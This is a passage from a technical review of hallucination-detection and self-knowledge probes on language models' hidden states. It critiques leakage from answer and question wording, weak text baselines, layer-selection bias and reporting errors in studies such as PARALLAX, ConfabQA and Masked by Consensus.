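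Even a correctly applied flag wouldn't show that a probe uses the text cue, just as a strong hypothesis-only baseline doesn't show what a full NLI model uses. A conditional comparison, which measures what the hidden states add to text features, would be more informative. Another option is to score the probe only on pairs whose answers have the same length and a similar style.

Results above 0.85 get two further checks. A bootstrap resamples the test items 1,000 times to give a 95% interval for the AUROC. A permutation check shuffles the test labels 30 times and confirms that the average AUROC is near 0.5. To count as validated, a result must have an interval that stays above 0.80 and must beat TXTEMB by more than 0.05.

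Neither the bootstrap nor the permutation check can detect a leak, since a probe that measured only length would pass both. The intervals are also narrower than they should be. Hussain and Kantarcioglu hold out a fifth of each corpus for testing, which is 100 items for HaluBench. With 100 items and an AUROC of 0.915, the uncertainty is about 0.06 in either direction. They report an interval of 0.889 to 0.938, roughly what we'd expect from all 500 items. Either they pooled predictions from several splits or the intervals include training items. If the true uncertainty is 0.06, a margin of 0.05 is too small to distinguish from noise.

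The verification table is also inconsistent with the main results, listing DRIFT at 0.89 on MedHallu where the main table has 0.55. Until someone reconciles the two, the paper's individual numbers are less reliable than its general warning about supplied answers.

### Generated answers

The main positive result of *PARALLAX* is on HaluBench, where SAPLMA and DRIFT both reach 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and average 0.88 across the twelve models. TXTEMB reaches only 0.77, so similarity to the reference doesn't account for their whole score.

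Answer length and topic might also give away the label. HaluBench mixes several domains, and if hallucinations are more common in some of them, a probe can score well by recognising the domain. Some of the results are consistent with such a simple cue. The best method does about as well with 20 training examples as with the full training set. Model size also hardly matters. DRIFT scores 0.90 on HaluBench with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 and 0.915 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. On TruthfulQA, it scores 0.59 with the same Gemma model and 0.81 with the largest Qwen model, as we would expect if the probe relied on what a model knows. This evidence is only suggestive, since the HaluBench task may be easy enough for a small model. The labels come from an automated judge by the company Patronus AI. According to *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), Lynx, one of the company's judge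 models, decides whether an answer is faithful to an accompanying document, and that depends more on reading the document than on prior knowledge.

In a transfer test, a DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.725 on HaluBench, higher than on any other corpus tested. If the probe learned mostly surface cues from HaluEval, HaluBench probably contains some of those cues too. But DRIFT scored only 0.64 on HaluEval itself in the same test, compared with 0.96 in the main results, so the transfer result is weak evidence.

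Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth and that none is significantly better than chance. But their results table has two scores outside that range, 0.39 for a method called PRISM and 0.78 for a probe on how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. The 0.78, if correct, contradicts their description of RAGTruth as unsolved.

The low scores on RAGTruth might also come from mismatched labels. Human experts labelled specific responses that a document-retrieval system produced when RAGTruth was made. If Llama read those responses, they were still supplied answers, but without deliberate errors. If Llama wrote new responses, the experts' labels don't apply to them, and any detector should score near chance. The paper says that the model responds freely on this corpus, which would mean it wrote new responses. Mismatched labels could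 also explain the drop on HaluEval from 0.96 to 0.62, because the new answers needed new labels and the paper doesn't explain who provided them. *OpenHalDet* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by having the model under study write each response and saving its hidden states as it writes.

The decoding setting is another reason to doubt that most established methods fail. Several of them draw ten random answers to a question and measure how much these differ. But the appendix to *PARALLAX* states that every generation pass used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. Ten greedy answers to the same prompt are identical, so a method that measures their disagreement gives every question the same score and gets an AUROC of 0.5. INSIDE, which measures how far the hidden states of the sampled answers spread, scores exactly 0.50 on four of the six corpora. The appendix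 may be wrong about the setting, but the experiment as described could not have tested these methods.

Replacing supplied answers with generated ones doesn't remove surface cues. *HalluCXR* (2026) tests models that describe chest X-rays in their own words. Outputs with hallucinations average 1,297 characters and clean ones 402. Length alone predicts hallucination with an AUROC of 0.78 across all models and 0.91 for one of them. A logistic regression on length reached 0.843, and adding the model's confidence and the question type raised that only to 0.858. Length is a real sign of error here, but a probe that predicts hallucination no better than length does doesn't show that the model represents its own errors.

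### Near-perfect probes on supplied answers

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports some of the highest scores on these corpora. The study uses three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and takes 400 items from each of four datasets. It appends one supplied answer to the question, runs the model once, and trains a probe on the hidden state at the answer's last token. Here are the AUROC ranges across the three models:

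| Dataset | Linear probe | INSIDE | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.997–0.998 | 0.44–0.53 | 0.47–0.52 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.90–0.92 | 0.43–0.53 | 0.48–0.54 |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 0.92–0.96 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.43–0.50 |
| Synthetic facts | 0.998–1.00 | 0.49–0.53 | 0.50 |

Aiersilan explains why INSIDE and self-consistency, which measures how much sampled answers agree, perform at chance. Both methods sample new answers from the question alone and don't use the supplied answer. The right and wrong answers to a question share the same prompt, so these methods can't distinguish them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that probes are better detectors.

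The study reports no text-only baseline, so we don't know how much of the 0.997 could come from the answers' wording alone. Another result makes a surface cue plausible. Attention entropy measures how evenly a token spreads its attention over the text before it. In the first of the model's 28 or 32 blocks, this measure alone separates right from hallucinated HaluEval answers with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant part of the supplied passage when the passage supports the answer. But the first block has done very little processing, and its entropy also depends on the number of tokens and which one comes last. The same result could therefore occur if hallucinated answers are longer, or if they end in a full stop and right answers don't.

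The probe may have achieved its perfect scores on synthetic facts by simply memorising statements. Aiersilan builds the facts from 30 countries, 20 chemical elements, 20 books and 8 planets, with one true and one false statement for each. That makes 156 statements, but the dataset has 400. Unless Aiersilan wrote several versions of each statement, many test statements also appear in the training set.

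These results are also hard to reconcile with *PARALLAX*, where SAPLMA scores 0.54 on HaluEval. Aiersilan gets 0.998 with essentially the same probe on a smaller model. The prompts or the implementation must differ in some important way, so a probe's score on HaluEval depends on more than the dataset.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, do test for a surface cue, though only for length. They train logistic regressions on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of supplied answers, and the average AUROC is 0.952. Length alone scores far lower:

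| Dataset | Length only | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.546 | 0.940 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.610 | 0.961 |
| FaithDial (dialogue) | 0.511 | 0.954 |

Removing the part of the hidden states that length predicts changes the AUROC by at most 0.003, so length doesn't explain these scores. Vocabulary, hedging and punctuation might, but Lee and colleagues report no baseline that uses the words. The nearest figure is TXTEMB's 0.69 on TruthfulQA, well below 0.94, but a trained word classifier could score higher.

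Lee and colleagues have other arguments that the signal is genuine, including their finding that it lies mostly along one direction, the difference δ between the average hidden state of hallucinated answers and that of factual ones. Removing this direction lowers the AUROC to 0.499, but that would happen whatever the signal was, even if the probe relied only on writing style. Logistic regression stops adjusting its weights when the sum of (pᵢ − yᵢ)hᵢ over the training items is zero, where pᵢ is the predicted probability, yᵢ the label and hᵢ the hidden state. If all weights are zero, pᵢ is the same for every item and the sum is proportional to the difference between the two averages. Removing δ makes that difference zero, so the best classifier's weights are all zero.

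They also find that δ differs greatly between datasets, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA that cover different question categories. They take this as evidence that each dataset contains its own type of hallucination. But the same people wrote both halves of TruthfulQA, so δ would show the same pattern if it encoded their writing habits.

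Lee and colleagues' strongest evidence is an intervention on Qwen2.5-7B, which they describe as a pilot on one model and one dataset. Adding δ to the model's hidden states, or subtracting it, moved accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions over a range of 0.058, while ten random directions had no systematic effect. This shows that δ influences which answer the model prefers. But δ was derived from the same benchmark, so the intervention may only have made the model prefer options written in the style of the right answers.

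In another small pilot, Lee and colleagues applied the δ from supplied TruthfulQA answers to answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written itself. The AUROC was 0.477, whereas δ alone had scored about 0.82 on supplied answers with the base version of the model. A leak would explain the drop, because Qwen's own answers don't share the writing habits of the people who wrote TruthfulQA. A real difference between how a model represents errors it reads and errors it makes would also explain it, and is closer to the interpretation that Lee and colleagues prefer. If a classifier trained on the words of the supplied answers also scored around 0.95, the leak would be the more likely explanation.

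## Predicting a model's errors from the wording of the question

A probe can avoid cues in the answer by reading the hidden state before the model has written anything. But the probe still has access to the question, whose wording often shows how hard it is. If a model gets most questions about 2025 wrong, a classifier can predict those errors from the year alone.

### ConfabQA and its four text baselines

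Kazei built the benchmark ConfabQA to avoid one common form of this problem. Question sets about time often combine well-known older facts with events from after the model's training cutoff. The model answers most of the older questions correctly but wasn't trained on the newer events, so "correct" and "before the cutoff" become nearly the same label. A probe trained to predict correctness on such a set may detect only whether the question mentions a recent year.

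ConfabQA therefore adds older facts that were probably in the model's training data but that it is likely to get wrong. One question asks who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B, the small model that Kazei studies most closely, confidently gives another name. The benchmark has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 concern well-known facts from before the cutoff (Qwen3-1.7B answers 62% correctly), 153 concern obscure facts from before it (33%), and 488 concern later facts (20%). Which of these three groups a question belongs to therefore still predicts correctness, though much less reliably than in a set without the obscure questions.

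Four baselines predict the same labels without the hidden states. The first is a logistic regression on TF-IDF word counts. The second uses numbers computed from the question, such as its length, the year it mentions, and its counts of digits, commas and capitalised words. The third adds the domain, and the fourth also adds the category, which records how hard the annotator expected the question to be. This gives the fourth baseline a deliberate advantage, because the model's input does not include the category.

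The probe compresses the hidden state at the last token of the question to 16 numbers with PCA and feeds them to a logistic regression. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, at the best layer of Qwen3-1.7B. The last column is the probe's accuracy minus that of the best of the four baselines.

| Prediction | Items | Majority | TF-IDF | Text numbers | + domain | + category | Probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
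| Correct, all questions | 784 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct, before the cutoff | 296 | 52.7 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| Correct, obscure only | 153 | 66.7 | 75.2 | 83.0 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |

The second row shows how misleading the majority baseline can be. Before the cutoff, the probe beats it by 32 points, but the text baselines account for 29 of those points without using the model. With only the majority baseline for comparison, the 32-point gap would look like strong evidence of self-knowledge.

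The baselines probably do so well because of how the questions were written. ConfabQA's questions come from 21 files of templates. One template asks who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in a given year. A question's length and number of capital letters may be enough to identify its template, and some topics are much easier for the model than others. The model answers 77% of the older history questions correctly but only 29% of the older science questions. The random splits also put questions from the same template in both the training and test sets. Kazei expects this to help the baselines at least as much as the probe, but did not test it by keeping all questions from each template in the same set.

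Kazei describes all three correctness gains as within the noise between test folds, where accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 to 6 points. This comparison is rough because the probe and the baselines share the same folds, so their difference can vary less than either score. A better check repeats the comparison on 30 random subsamples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect items. On all questions, the gain averages 4.3 points and is positive in every subsample. On questions from before the cutoff and on obscure questions, it averages about 1 point and is sometimes negative.

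The hidden state probably adds a little on the full set, possibly because of refusals. Refusals count as incorrect, and all 147 are on questions from after the cutoff. Detecting upcoming refusals would therefore help a probe on the full set but not on the older questions.

### Why refusals are easier to predict

The probe separates refusals from wrong answers much better than the text baselines. On questions from after the cutoff, where dates can't help predict refusals, the gain rises to 9.6 points. Kazei explains that the model itself decides whether to refuse, so the hidden state that produces the decision must encode it. Correctness depends on how an answer relates to the world, and a model can produce a wrong answer without any internal record that it is wrong.

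However, the probe mostly detects the word that the model is about to write. Nearly all of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and the probe works best at the last layer, one step before the model chooses its first word. When Kazei passed the probe's direction through the model's output layer, which turns hidden states into next-word scores, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". This information comes from inside the model, but it is weak evidence about whether the model knows the answer.

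The contrast with correctness also depends on which model grades the answers. In the main results, Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers. A second grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search, agreed with it on 87% of the items and was stricter on most of the rest. With Gemini's labels, the probe's gain over TF-IDF fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points for refusals and rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points for correctness. Kazei reports that both gains stay positive, but the gain for correctness is now larger than the gain for refusals. The rerun used only the TF-IDF baseline, so we don't know how much of the 9.8-point gain would remain over a baseline that uses the difficulty category.

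### The best of 29 layers

Comparing the probe's best score from 29 sets of hidden states (28 layers and the input) with the best of only four baselines favours the probe. Suppose that all the classifiers are equally good and that the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best of 29 scores would then be about 2.0σ too high on average, and the best of four about 1.0σ too high. The probe would therefore score about 1.0σ higher on average, even though the hidden states add nothing.

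The actual bias is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and make similar mistakes. Kazei measured it by shuffling the labels to remove any real signal and again taking the best layer. The probe still beat the TF-IDF baseline by 0.6 points on average, and its gain was at most 1.3 points in 95% of the shuffles. A 1-point gain could therefore come from selection alone, but the 7.4-point gain on refusals is too large for selection to explain. On obscure questions, the probe lost by 2.5 points even with the advantage of choosing the best layer.

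The bias grows as the test set shrinks, because σ increases. It disappears if the researcher chooses the layer on separate data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, for example, used 10,000 trivia questions only for choosing the layer.

### A much larger gain on Llama 3.2 3B

Correctness probes on small models can clearly outperform baselines that use only the question's text, though we might not conclude this from Qwen3-1.7B alone. Kazei then ran the same comparison on two public question sets, TriviaQA and PopQA (which turns entries from the database Wikidata into questions). On Llama 3.2 3B, the probe beat the best text baseline by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA. On Qwen3-1.7B, the margins were 4.4 and 9.6 points, respectively.

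Llama refuses far more often than Qwen, declining 63% of the PopQA questions, so its probe might only be detecting refusals. Kazei tested this by removing the refusals. The results below are percent accuracies on sets that are half correct and half wrong.

| Dataset | Model | Probe | Best text baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 79.2 | 75.9 | +3.3 |
| PopQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 82.4 | 61.6 | +20.8 |
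| TriviaQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 69.4 | 60.0 | +9.4 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2 | 56.5 | +17.7 |

Most of Llama's gain remains. But on PopQA the two probes are almost equally accurate, and most of the difference in gain comes from the text baseline, which does 14 points worse on Llama. Kazei cites the lower baseline as evidence that the baseline does not explain the gap between the models, which seems backwards. The results show that Llama's errors are harder to predict from the wording of the question, but not that its hidden states are much better at predicting correctness.

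Sample size may explain part of this. Without refusals, the Llama set has 204 PopQA questions and the Qwen set has 710, and a word-count classifier needs many examples. But sample size can't be the whole explanation, because the gain for the larger Qwen3-4B is only 5.8 points on about as many PopQA questions as Llama had before refusals were removed. The Qwen3-4B result also makes model size an unlikely cause. Kazei suggests that Llama's training is responsible, since it included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways.

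PopQA and TriviaQA also have no label for expected difficulty that a baseline could use. On ConfabQA, one baseline had such a label, and Llama's gain over it on all questions was only 2.4 points. Kazei sampled the PopQA questions by how popular their answers are but lists no baseline that uses popularity. A classifier can't learn which names are famous from word counts in a few hundred questions, but it probably can from a language model's hidden states. We therefore can't tell whether the 25 points come from information in the hidden states about what Llama can answer or about which names are famous.

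Kazei also trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other two. Llama's probe kept about 81% of its margin, while the average margins for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B fell below zero. These margins are measured against the majority class, not the text baselines. More than half of Llama's total margin on the new datasets comes from the two tests on ConfabQA, where the model refuses nearly every question from after the cutoff and the best text baseline is 92% accurate. A probe that detected only refusals would do well there. The transfer result would be more convincing with the refusals removed.

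### Transfer from trivia to other questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use a stronger text baseline and test transfer on more datasets. Their baseline, called the assessor, is a logistic regression on a 3,072-dimensional OpenAI embedding of the question. They trained the assessor and the probe on TriviaQA and tested both on five other datasets, none of them multiple-choice. Three ask for the country a city is in, a notable person's birth year, or the country that won an Olympic gold medal. The other two are simple arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The table gives the AUROCs of the probe and the assessor, averaged over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

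| Test set | Assessor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Cities | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Olympic medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On TriviaQA, an assessor that uses only the question's text predicts success better than a probe on the hidden states for five of the six models, all but the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. On the next four datasets, the probe beats the assessor in 23 of 24 comparisons. This pattern is clear even though the paper's text overstates some of the margins. For birth years, the text reports a lead of 10 to 22 points over the best baseline, but the results table shows 6 to 12.

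Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the assessor relies on correlations specific to trivia questions, while the probe detects a signal of the model's own competence. But the two also use different classifiers. The probe's direction is the difference between two averages, while the assessor fits 3,072 weights to the trivia labels. The simpler method might transfer better whichever representation it uses, and it might also explain why the probe does worse on TriviaQA. Running both methods on both representations would separate the effect of the classifier from that of the representation.

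A general difficulty signal would also transfer. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, the probe gave its highest scores to those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Questions about famous people are easier for almost any model, so a probe that tracks fame would do well on trivia, cities and birth years. A text embedding may represent fame less clearly than a large language model does, which makes another language model's hidden states a tougher baseline. Sums with larger numbers are presumably harder, so a digit count might predict success about as well as the probe does. The assessor could hardly learn this pattern from trivia, so its AUROC of 0.44 doesn't measure how well the text of a sum predicts success.

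On GSM8K, no method scores above 0.61 for any model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that recalling facts and doing arithmetic involve different internal mechanisms, but the same probe does very well on simple arithmetic. It fails specifically on word problems when it is trained on trivia. They report decent results on every dataset when the probe is trained on that dataset, so the hidden states do help predict success on GSM8K, though not along the direction learned from trivia.

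### A BERT baseline for mathematical reasoning

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, would end in the right answer. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of maths problems. Each combination of model and problem set had 10,000 training and 1,000 test problems, half of which the model solved correctly. The probe is a small neural network. The baseline is the same type of network trained on features from BERT, which processes the text but has no access to the model solving the problem.

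Here are the accuracies in percent before the model has written anything, when chance is 50%.

| Model | Problems | BERT | Probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AQuA (algebra) | 53.5 | 60.0 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese school maths | 66.2 | 69.1 | +2.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AQuA (algebra) | 60.1 | 64.7 | +4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 | +3.0 |
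| Mistral-7B | Chinese school maths | 65.5 | 67.1 | +1.6 |

The probe outperforms BERT in every comparison, but on the Olympiad and school problems BERT achieves 72% to 91% of the probe's advantage over chance. The Olympiad set collects problems from contests, forums, books and summer schools, so a text classifier may recognise the harder sources. Afzal and colleagues argue that the hidden states contain information about intermediate calculations, which BERT can't get from shallow cues. The probe's gains over BERT are compatible with that, but they would also occur if Llama and Mistral were better at estimating the difficulty of a maths problem than BERT, a much smaller and older model.

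Choosing the best-performing layer may account for some of the smaller gains. Afzal and colleagues trained a probe on each of Llama's 33 sets of hidden states and plotted each probe's test accuracy, but they did not clearly explain how they chose the layer for the main comparison. If they chose it by test accuracy, a gain of 1.6 points on 1,000 problems would be weak evidence of a real improvement.

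Afzal and colleagues also gave both classifiers the first 10%, 20% and so on of the model's reasoning. The probe stays ahead throughout on the Olympiad problems, but on Mistral's AQuA answers BERT is ahead after 10% of the reasoning and again from 60% to 90%. They found a likely reason in the text of Mistral's answers. When Mistral's result matches none of the multiple-choice options, it often writes that the question or the options must contain a mistake. Such answers are usually wrong, and BERT can learn this from the words alone.

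For Llama, BERT's accuracy tends to fall slightly as it is given more of the reasoning. Afzal and colleagues attribute this to BERT's limited ability to follow complex arguments, but the cause may instead be BERT's input limit of 512 tokens. Llama's Olympiad solutions average about 400 tokens, not counting the problem, so BERT may never have received the end of the longer ones.

### Estimating how much comes from the question

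Seo and colleagues turn the text baseline into a measure of self-awareness. They assume that a hidden state contains information about the question, such as its topic, and information about the model, such as whether it has the relevant knowledge. They estimate the contribution of the second kind by subtraction:

model's contribution ≈ score of the probe − score of the question classifier

The question classifier has the same architecture as the probe but takes as input an embedding from sBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters. Seo and colleagues assume that sBERT can capture a question's topic or type but is too small to store many facts. If the classifier can predict whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly, the prediction must come from the question.

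Across six datasets, the question classifier's AUROC ranges from 0.67 to 0.83. It is highest on ParaRel, a set of factual questions grouped by the relation they ask about. There, the probe scores 0.888 and the question classifier 0.826, which leaves a difference of 0.062 to attribute to the model.

The wording of a question predicts errors for different reasons in different datasets. Some questions have several right answers but only one in the answer key. For a ParaRel question about what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, the only accepted answer is physics, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. A classifier can learn that answers about fields of work are usually marked wrong without learning anything about what the model knows. In Mintaka, another question set, Llama-3-8B answers 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of questions with numerical answers. Random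 guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right on average, so the format helps predict whether the model is correct.

Seo and colleagues then tested ParaRel probes on domains missing from the training data. The question classifier's score fell from 0.826 to 0.576 and the probe's from 0.888 to 0.703. The difference between them doubled to 0.128. They interpret this as the probe making more use of information about the model once the shortcuts are gone. But on Explain, which asks for longer answers, the same change cut the difference from 0.153 to 0.067.

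Some of the published differences are wrong. On the original Mintaka data, the probe scores 0.771 and the question classifier 0.667, a difference of 0.104, but the paper reports 0.085. That figure seems to come from subtracting 0.6855, the question classifier's accuracy on a different dataset, HaluEval. With the correction, the model's contribution is larger, and it increases by 0.012 rather than 0.031 when yes-or-no and numerical questions are removed.

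There is also a problem with the subtraction itself. Seo and colleagues present it as a special case of the Shapley value, a way to divide a joint result among the things that produced it. Write v for the score that a given set of information allows. With question information Q and model information M, the Shapley value of M is

½ [ v(Q, M) − v(Q) ] + ½ [ v(M) − v(nothing) ]

The subtraction gives only the first bracket. Nobody can compute the second, because no one knows how to extract the model's information without the question's. When the two kinds of information overlap, the first bracket alone attributes everything they share to the question. Conversely, any question information that sBERT misses counts as self-awareness. sBERT, a 22.7-million-parameter encoder, may well miss how famous a person is.

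A single number from the model sometimes predicts its errors better than a probe on the whole hidden state. Seo and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On the unfamiliar ParaRel domains, this confidence score reached an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.703 for the probe. On familiar domains, it reached 0.692, far below the probe's 0.888. They argue that a single number can carry little information about the topic, so it can't benefit much from topic shortcuts or lose much without them.

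### Whether difficulty is a leak

A system that only has to flag likely errors can use the question's difficulty as a signal. The methods in *Self-Knowledge Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Large Language Models* (2023) decide whether a model can answer a question by itself or needs additional information. Two of the four methods prompt the model itself. The other two use smaller outside models, one as a trained classifier and the other to search for similar past questions. The classifier doesn't need access to the model's hidden states for this purpose, as long as it correctly predicts when the model needs help.

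Controlling for question difficulty can also hide real self-knowledge. A model might know every fact about famous people and nothing about anyone else, and its hidden states might represent exactly which facts it knows. A baseline with a measure of fame would predict this model's errors perfectly, so the gain from the hidden states would be zero even though the model has perfect self-knowledge. A gain near zero on ConfabQA therefore means that the probe gives us little evidence of self-knowledge in Qwen3-1.7B, but it doesn't prove that the model has none.

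Question difficulty is a confound for the claim that a model knows what it knows. Seo and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at history but knows a lot about Abraham Lincoln. A predictor based on topic would flag the model's answers about Lincoln as unreliable, but a predictor based on the model's own knowledge would not. Their predictions differ only on such exceptions, which an average over a whole dataset can hide.

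Some tests of self-knowledge don't depend on what the model knows. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether 20 language models could identify unanswerable questions. Seo and colleagues object that a question like "Do you like to go to the mountains?" has the same label for every model, however much the model knows about mountains. Recognising that the question is unanswerable takes reading comprehension, and a question-only classifier could in principle get a perfect score.

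Even someone who only wants to flag errors needs to know which kind of difficulty the probe has learned. Questions about famous subjects are probably easier in most datasets, but answers about fields of work are usually marked wrong only while the answer key is incomplete. The ParaRel probe looked reliable, with an AUROC of 0.888, but it lost nearly half of its advantage over chance on questions from new domains.

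## Another model's reading of the same question as a baseline

A word-count classifier is a weak baseline for a probe. The probe may beat it only because hidden states represent text better than word counts do, and the hidden states of any good language model would have that advantage.

Kirin shows that a probe's advantage depends on the baseline. On synthetic logic questions, a probe on a model's hidden states over the question and the first 48 tokens of its reasoning predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.758. A TF-IDF classifier on the same text reaches 0.641, which gives the probe a lead of 0.118. But DeBERTa-v3-large, a pretrained language model that Kirin fine-tuned for the task, reaches 0.770. Kirin also fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the same text, and it reached only 0.552, below the TF-IDF classifier. DeBERTa fell to 0.523 when Kirin changed the labelling rule to use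 the first final answer in each text instead of the last. Both scores are probably low because fine-tuning a large network on a small dataset is unreliable.

A fairer comparison is to leave the second model unchanged and train the same kind of simple probe on its hidden states. Both probes then use a rich representation of the question, but only one uses hidden states from the model whose errors we want to predict.

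### Three models predicting each other's errors

Ashuach and colleagues run this comparison in *Masked by Consensus*. They call the model whose correctness they predict the target and the model whose hidden states they use the source. A self-probe uses the target's own states, and an external probe uses another model's. Both are logistic regressions on the hidden state at the last token of the question, and both learn from the target's record of right and wrong answers. The quantity of interest is

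premium gap = AUROC of the self-probe − AUROC of the best external probe

The targets are Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and each also serves as a source for the other two. A fourth source, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turns text into vectors and does not answer questions. Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA (without its supporting documents) test factual recall, while MATH and GSM1K test mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues train a probe at every fifth layer and average the AUROCs, so a lucky choice of layer can't inflate the self-probe's score.

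The table gives the premium gaps, first on all test questions and then on those where the target and the source differ in correctness.

| Dataset | Gemma, all | Llama, all | Qwen, all | Gemma, differ | Llama, differ | Qwen, differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | +0.017 | +0.002 | −0.005 | +0.023 | +0.032 | +0.016 |
| TriviaQA | +0.018 | 0.000 | −0.010 | +0.034 | +0.018 | +0.015 |
| HotpotQA | +0.021 | −0.012 | −0.007 | +0.025 | +0.020 | +0.015 |
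| MATH | −0.006 | −0.005 | 0.000 | −0.010 | −0.011 | −0.004 |
| GSM1K | −0.025 | −0.014 | −0.011 | −0.035 | +0.012 | −0.060 |

Across all test questions, a model's own states predict its correctness little or no better than another model's states do. Only Gemma's self-probe has a statistically significant lead, and only on factual questions. Gemma's states are usually also the best at predicting the other two models' correctness, so this lead may come from representing questions better rather than from self-knowledge.

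On Mintaka, a probe's apparent advantage is much smaller when the baseline is a stronger outside model. Seo and colleagues' probe on Llama-3-8B beat their small text encoder by about 0.10. In another study, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B beat outside models of similar size by 0.002. The two studies use different probes and slightly different target models, but most of the 0.10 lead probably came from information that a stronger model could have found in the question.

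### Why agreement between models hides self-knowledge

A gap of zero may mean either that the target's states contain no special information about its own correctness or that the outside model has a good substitute for that information. For example, suppose Llama's hidden states record whether Llama can recall the capital of Australia. If Gemma usually recalls the same facts as Llama, this record also predicts Gemma's success. An external probe on Llama's states can then match Gemma's self-probe by using Llama's private information about itself.

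The models often agree. Averaged over pairs of models, both are right or both are wrong on 77% to 83% of questions in the factual datasets, 72% in MATH and 82% in GSM1K. Ashuach and colleagues summarise this as about 80% for factual questions and 75% for mathematics. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions even if their errors were independent. The substitute works only to the extent that agreement exceeds the level expected by chance.

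To remove the substitute, Ashuach and colleagues test the probes only on the disagreement subset, the questions that one model answers correctly and the other doesn't. They still train on all questions, because in the disagreement subset the target's label is always the opposite of the source's. An external probe trained on that subset could learn to detect when the source is wrong and predict that the target is right. It might score very well without any information about the target, because the selection of questions would have leaked the label.

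On the disagreement subsets, the self-probe has a statistically significant lead in all nine factual comparisons. The result also holds when small neural networks replace the linear probes. The self-probe has no consistent lead in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of their correctness on factual questions but not on mathematical ones.

They describe the factual advantage as about 5%, but this isn't a difference of 5 points in AUROC. It is the premium gap as a share of the distance between the best external probe and a perfect score:

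share = (self − best external) / (1 − best external)

The average gap across layers is about 0.022 in AUROC, but the gap is near zero in early layers and grows with depth. If each probe uses its best layer, the nine gaps range from 0.030 to 0.081.

### What the disagreement subset does to both probes

The self-probe outperforms the best external probe on the disagreement subset, but both predict poorly there. We can recover their scores by rearranging the formula for the share. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the best external probe falls from about 0.73 on all questions to 0.50 on the disagreement subset, while the self-probe falls from 0.75 to 0.53. Across the nine comparisons, the self-probes score between about 0.50 and 0.57 on this subset.

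Ashuach and colleagues attribute the lower scores to uncertainty, since models tend to disagree on questions near the limit of what they know. But the scores would fall even without this. Suppose two models each answer a question correctly with probability p, which depends only on the question's difficulty, and their results are otherwise independent. Each model has probability p(1 − p) of being the only one that is right. When exactly one is right, it is therefore equally likely to be either, however hard the question is, so shared difficulty can't help a probe on the disagreement subset. A self-probe's drop from 0.75 to 0.53 suggests that most of its ordinary score came from difficulty or something else the models share.

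A possible objection is that the disagreement questions are unusual and self-probes work better on unusual questions. Ashuach and colleagues reply that a general shift should hurt both probes equally, whereas the external probes degrade substantially and the self-probes keep an advantage. The scores support this less clearly than the reply suggests, because both probes lose roughly 0.2 and the external probe loses only about 0.02 more on average. A shift doesn't have to affect two different representations by the same amount, so the reply doesn't rule out the objection.

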